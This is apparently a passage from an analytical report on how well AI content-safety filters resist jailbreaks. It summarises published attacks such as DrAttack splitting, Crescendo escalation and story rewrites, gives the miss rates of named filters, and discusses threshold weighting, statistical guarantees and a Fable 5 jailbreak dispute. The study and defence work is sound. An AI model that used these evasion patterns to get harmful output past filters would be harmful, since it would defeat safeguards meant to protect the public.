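$$\frac{P}{F+P}$$

of the time.

| Hours to find an attack | Hours to notice and patch it | Share of time with a working attack |
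|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 19% |
| 2 | 24 | 92% |
| 100 | 720 | 88% |

Automated attacks could move a service from the first row to the second. Splitting could move it to the third, because an operator may take weeks to notice an attack made of harmless-looking pieces. An attacker who starts looking for the next method before the operator patches the current one would have access for even longer. Patching also can't take back the answers an attacker has already collected, so it isn't much use unless the operator finds split attacks quickly.

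## What can a filter built for ordinary use fairly claim?

A filter that fails against an adaptive attacker may still work well against everyone else. Whether a developer can fairly claim protection therefore depends on which users the claim covers and whether the developer tested the filter against such users.

### Four users and the tests they require

Some people ask a harmless question and accidentally get a harmful answer. To claim that a filter protects them, a developer has to collect harmful responses to harmless prompts, ideally from real traffic, and measure how many the filter stops. With a small collection, the developer can make only a modest claim. Even if the filter catches all of 300 such responses, its true miss rate could be 1%, because a filter with that miss rate would catch all 300 about 5% of the time.

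A filter built for ordinary use should be tested on direct requests for harmful material that were absent from its training, along with harmless requests on the same topics. The test should include conversations as well as single prompts, because someone who asks about a task one step at a time may split it without trying to evade the filter.

To claim that a filter stops people who copy known jailbreaks, the developer needs to test it against published methods and report the result for each one separately. An average can hide one method that nearly always works, and that is the method people will copy. The results also go out of date whenever someone publishes a new method.

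An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the filter, so no fixed set of prompts can support a claim of protection against one. To test such a claim, skilled people and automated searches have to attack the finished filter, with at least as much feedback as a real attacker would get. The developer can then report how much effort the attacks took and what they achieved. Recall, the share of harmful attempts the filter caught, would be less informative, because an attacker who fails a hundred times can keep using the attempt that works.

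### Known jailbreaks against six filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten published attacks on open and commercial language models. PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter use software to search for prompts that work. DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon hide the request in a story, a rewritten scenario or a programming task. DrAttack splits the prompt into simpler parts, and Crescendo escalates over several turns. The tenth, Adaptive, adjusts to the guarded model's defences.

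The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, PromptGuard, InjecGuard, GradSafe and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used here as a filter. GradSafe checks only prompts. Each of the others checks both the prompt and the response, and misses an attack only if it flags neither.

The test set, published in December 2025, contained 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. The last two columns show attacks on GPT-4o.

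| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless counterparts flagged | DrAttack attempts missed | Crescendo attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 17% | 4% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 46% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 90% | 3% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 3% | 1% |

The researchers conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. That standard is easy to meet, because a filter that flags everything detects every attack, and PromptGuard flagged every harmless request too. The results for o3 are better evidence, because o3 missed at most 6% of any attack on the two GPT-4 models. However, it took about 7 seconds per sample, compared with 0.03 seconds for Llama Guard.

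GradSafe's results show why a developer should report a filter's detection rate separately for each attack. The filter caught 98% of plain requests and 97% of Crescendo attempts, but only 10% of the attempts that split the prompt into parts.

The results are also stronger evidence about input filters than about output filters. Llama Guard flagged 95% of the Crescendo prompts but only 11% of the responses. Crescendo drew harmful answers to 43% of the requests, so even if every response Llama Guard flagged was harmful, checking the output caught only about a quarter of the harmful responses.

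Some of the published figures conflict, so small differences between filters deserve little weight. For example, the paper lists PromptGuard as flagging 99% of PAIR prompts to GPT-4o and also as missing 29% of those attempts.

Xin and colleagues ran each attack in its official form, without adapting it to the filters. Their study therefore supports claims about people who copy known jailbreaks, but not about adaptive attackers, who beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

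### Choosing a threshold means pricing the errors

The weighted sum that Kramár and colleagues used to set thresholds in their Gemini study gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on difficult harmless security questions 2. The chosen threshold $\tau^*$ is the one with the lowest weighted average error:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

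With these weights, one more percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is as bad as ten more points of missed attacks.

An invented filter with three possible thresholds shows how the weights determine the choice:

| Threshold | Ordinary traffic flagged | Difficult harmless questions flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.05% | 3% | 25% |

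At a threshold of 0.7, the Gemini weights give $50 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 10 + 5 \times 10 = 85$. The next table shows the same calculation for other weights. Dividing by the total weight wouldn't change which threshold is best.

| Weights: ordinary false alarms, missed attacks, difficult false alarms | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.7 | Total at 0.9 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 5, 2 | 115 | 85 | 133.5 | 0.7 |
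| 50, 1, 2 | 95 | 45 | 33.5 | 0.9 |
| 50, 25, 2 | 215 | 285 | 633.5 | 0.5 |
| 50, 5, 10 | 275 | 165 | 157.5 | 0.9 |

The last row might suit a service for security professionals, who would run into the difficult false alarms every day. In the Gemini study, the weight of 2 affected only the final test score, not the threshold, because the data used to choose the threshold contained no difficult security questions.

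Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the filters were missing so many. These are the results for the selected type of probe:

| Error | Weight of 1 on missed attacks | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Difficult harmless questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
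| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The new weights may also have led the researchers to pick a different training run of the probe, so the threshold may not account for the whole change.

The weights apply to error rates, so they don't directly show how much each individual error counts. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a percentage point of false alarms covers about 100,000 times as many requests as a percentage point of missed attacks. Weights of 5 for missed attacks and 50 for false alarms therefore treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights treat one missed attack as being as bad as about 100 false alarms. A developer who publishes the weights should also publish the assumed share of requests that are attacks.

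### Can a statistical guarantee survive an attacker?

Some methods choose the threshold so that an error rate stays below a stated limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, risk control, to streaming filters with a single fixed threshold. To set the threshold, the developer needs calibration data, which are labelled responses that were not used to train the filter.

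Suppose the developer wants to limit false alarms to a rate $\varepsilon$ and has $n$ harmless calibration responses. If a threshold flags $k$ of them, it is acceptable when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 999 harmless responses and a limit of 1%, the filter may flag at most nine of them. The developer picks the strictest threshold that stays within that limit, so that the filter catches as much harm as possible.

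This version guarantees the limit on average over possible calibration sets, so a filter calibrated on an unlucky set could still raise too many false alarms. A stronger version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it needs more data. To guarantee a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, the first version needs at least 1,999 harmless responses with no false alarms. The stronger version needs about 6,000, also with no false alarms, if the developer accepts a 5% chance of an unlucky set.

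Meeting a limit on false alarms doesn't make a filter useful, since a filter that never flags anything also meets it. In the researchers' tests on harmful content, the method kept false alarms within the limit, but recall depended on the filter that supplied the scores. A filter trained on FineHarm caught nearly all the harmful responses in that dataset, while Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a set of red-teaming dialogues.

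The same method can instead limit how often the filter misses harmful content, if it is calibrated on harmful examples. Schirmer and colleagues tested this version only on mathematics, where a "miss" meant failing to flag a wrong solution. The miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

Both guarantees assume that calibration data and later traffic come from the same distribution. The false alarm guarantee can survive an attack because it covers only harmless responses, which stay the same when an attacker changes how harmful content looks. It could still fail if ordinary users start asking different questions. The guarantee on missed harm is more vulnerable because it covers harmful content, which the attacker controls. Suppose a filter misses 5% of the harmful content in its calibration data but 60% of split content. If a tenth of harmful traffic is split,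 the filter misses 10.5% of harmful content overall, and if attackers split everything, it misses 60%.

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into one safe and 13 risk categories was right 78.5% of the time on plain prompts and 59.1% on adversarial rewrites. Some of those errors confuse one risk with another, so recall may have dropped less than accuracy.

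Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, tested related guarantees on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. When the data changed and the model's usual error rate exceeded the target, a fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 cases, and so did a method that kept adjusting the threshold. Kotte shows that the adjusting method failed because it learned only from the outputs it released. A monitor that received the correct answer for every item avoided certifying any of the 16 cases. The operator of a safety filter rarely has such feedback, because nobody reports a successful attack as a mistake.

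The operator could instead watch for unusual changes in the filter's scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) detected 86.8% of artificial changes this way, but the changed traffic consisted mostly of harmful prompts, and real attacks are much rarer. The test compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample, so one attack among 100 can move its statistic by at most 0.01. Leong's attempts to restore a guarantee after an alarm also often failed.

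### A model scope statement

A developer can make a fair claim by publishing the filter's limits alongside its results. The entries below describe a hypothetical filter for a chat service, with all error rates measured at the same threshold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Malware and network intrusion, but not fraud or other harms |
| Users covered | People who meet harmful output by accident, ask plainly or copy published jailbreaks |
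| Scoring context | The latest prompt and the response, up to 8,000 tokens |
| False positive rate and traffic | 0.05% of 200,000 harmless exchanges from one month; 4% of 1,000 harmless security questions |
| Recall on harmful answers to harmless prompts | 93% of 300 |
| Recall on plain requests | 96% of 1,000 |
| Recall on published jailbreaks | 90% of 1,000; 71% for the worst of 12 methods |
| Recall on content diluted within one response | 55% of 500 |
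| Known failures | Pieces in earlier turns or other sessions, long filler, disguises that the filter can't decode |
| Other safeguards relied on | Refusal training, account-level monitoring, identity checks for security professionals |

Pooling the four test sets would give a recall of 86%, which is not accurate for any of these users. The developer could also raise that figure by adding more plain requests to the test, without changing the filter.

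This filter doesn't read earlier turns, so the developer can't claim it catches content split across a conversation. The entry for other safeguards matters because an operator might attach the filter to a different model. If that model has no refusal training, far more harmful text will reach the filter, and more of it will get through even if recall stays the same.

Known failures should include technical ones. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens per verdict, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, because they ran out of tokens before answering. Software that replaces a missing score with a default could pass harmful text without anyone noticing.

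Publishing a filter's failures can help attackers, but a developer can name a type of weakness without explaining how to exploit it. For example, customers need to know that long filler defeats the filter, but they don't need to know which filler works best.

### What Anthropic claims for its filters

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited its published claims about the model's new protections to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The protections were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that let an attacker consistently extract long chains of useful information. Anthropic explicitly excluded non-universal jailbreaks and single facts that are commonly available.

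That restriction clearly defines the domain and the attack, but it excludes part of the splitting problem from the claim. An attacker who collects permitted facts one at a time stays within that exclusion until the facts form a workflow.

Anthropic has published a more detailed list of what the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block and allow. It intends to block clearly harmful work such as ransomware development. It also blocks penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses, until it has better ways to restrict this use to trustworthy users. It allows many lower-risk tasks, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin, and it doesn't intend to block ordinary debugging. Fraud and web scraping are outside the filters' scope. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and later monitoring as further safeguards. The list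 describes intended behaviour and doesn't include error rates for each category.

Anthropic published this list only after a dispute over what the filters were supposed to do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company suspended access for everyone.

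The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and that the work was routine defence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that the company had warned of narrow ones at launch. Anthropic objected to recalling a model because of a narrow jailbreak.

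The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is evidence that the classifier stops people who copy that technique, but little evidence that it stops someone who modifies it.

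This is Anthropic's account of a dispute in which it had a commercial interest. If the account is accurate, the Amazon report didn't contradict the company's main claim, because a narrow jailbreak can exist without a universal one. But a customer who had heard only that Fable 5 had exceptionally strong safeguards could reasonably have expected the filter to stop the technique. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outsider claimed to have broken the safeguards shortly after launch and that Anthropic rejected the claim.

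Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It is based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers who rated each finding separately could repeat the filter's mistake with split content, since several minor jailbreaks might together enable a serious attack. The draft therefore lets them raise the rating when findings combine into a greater risk.

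### Cheap protection and false assurance

A narrow filter may be worth using. Llama Guard caught 96% of plain harmful requests in Xin and colleagues' test, and a probe adds very little computation. Many people who ask for something harmful may give up after one refusal, and a filter can stop them even if an expert could get around it.

The case against relying on it is that the attempts it stops may account for little of the total harm. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful attempts, and each successful attempt by an adaptive attacker does 1,000 times as much damage as any other:

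| User | Attempts | Share stopped | Attempts that succeed | Damage from successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | 900 | 96% | 36 | 36 |
| Copies a known jailbreak | 90 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Adaptive attacker | 10 | 10% | 9 | 9,000 |

The filter stops 94.6% of the attempts but prevents only about 18% of the damage. If all harms were equally serious, it would prevent 94.6% of the damage too. The same filter could therefore be a good safeguard against insults and a poor one against weapons development.

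The filter can even increase the danger if a company decides, because of its average recall, to release a more capable model or drop another safeguard. A statement of the filter's scope reduces that risk only if the people making those decisions read it and not just the average.

### When to limit access or capability instead

When a single successful attack could cause mass casualties, a developer can't rely on fixing the filter after the first failure. The developer also can't guarantee a miss rate, because attackers adapt. In such a domain, blocking a whole subject may do less harm than trying to separate its harmful requests from its harmless ones.

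Suppose a block on all security requests stops every attack but flags every difficult harmless question and 1% of ordinary traffic. Under the earlier weights, its total is 250 whatever the weight on missed attacks, because it misses none. Once the weight on missed attacks exceeds 32, the block has a lower total than even the strictest of the three thresholds.

Anthropic made a similar choice for biology, because its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. When the biology filter flags a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An update in August 2026 cut these switches by about 85%, mostly to help with everyday health and education questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

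This limits capability only when the filter detects the subject, so a piece of a split task that doesn't look like biology still goes to the stronger model. A developer can avoid that weakness by withholding the stronger model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or by giving the dangerous capability only to people it has checked. For users who need fewer restrictions, Anthropic manually reviews the legitimacy of their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

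Such checks exclude some legitimate researchers, and an approved user can still misuse their access or have their account stolen. A company also has to have the checks ready before it needs them. In June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so every user lost access under an order aimed at foreign nationals.
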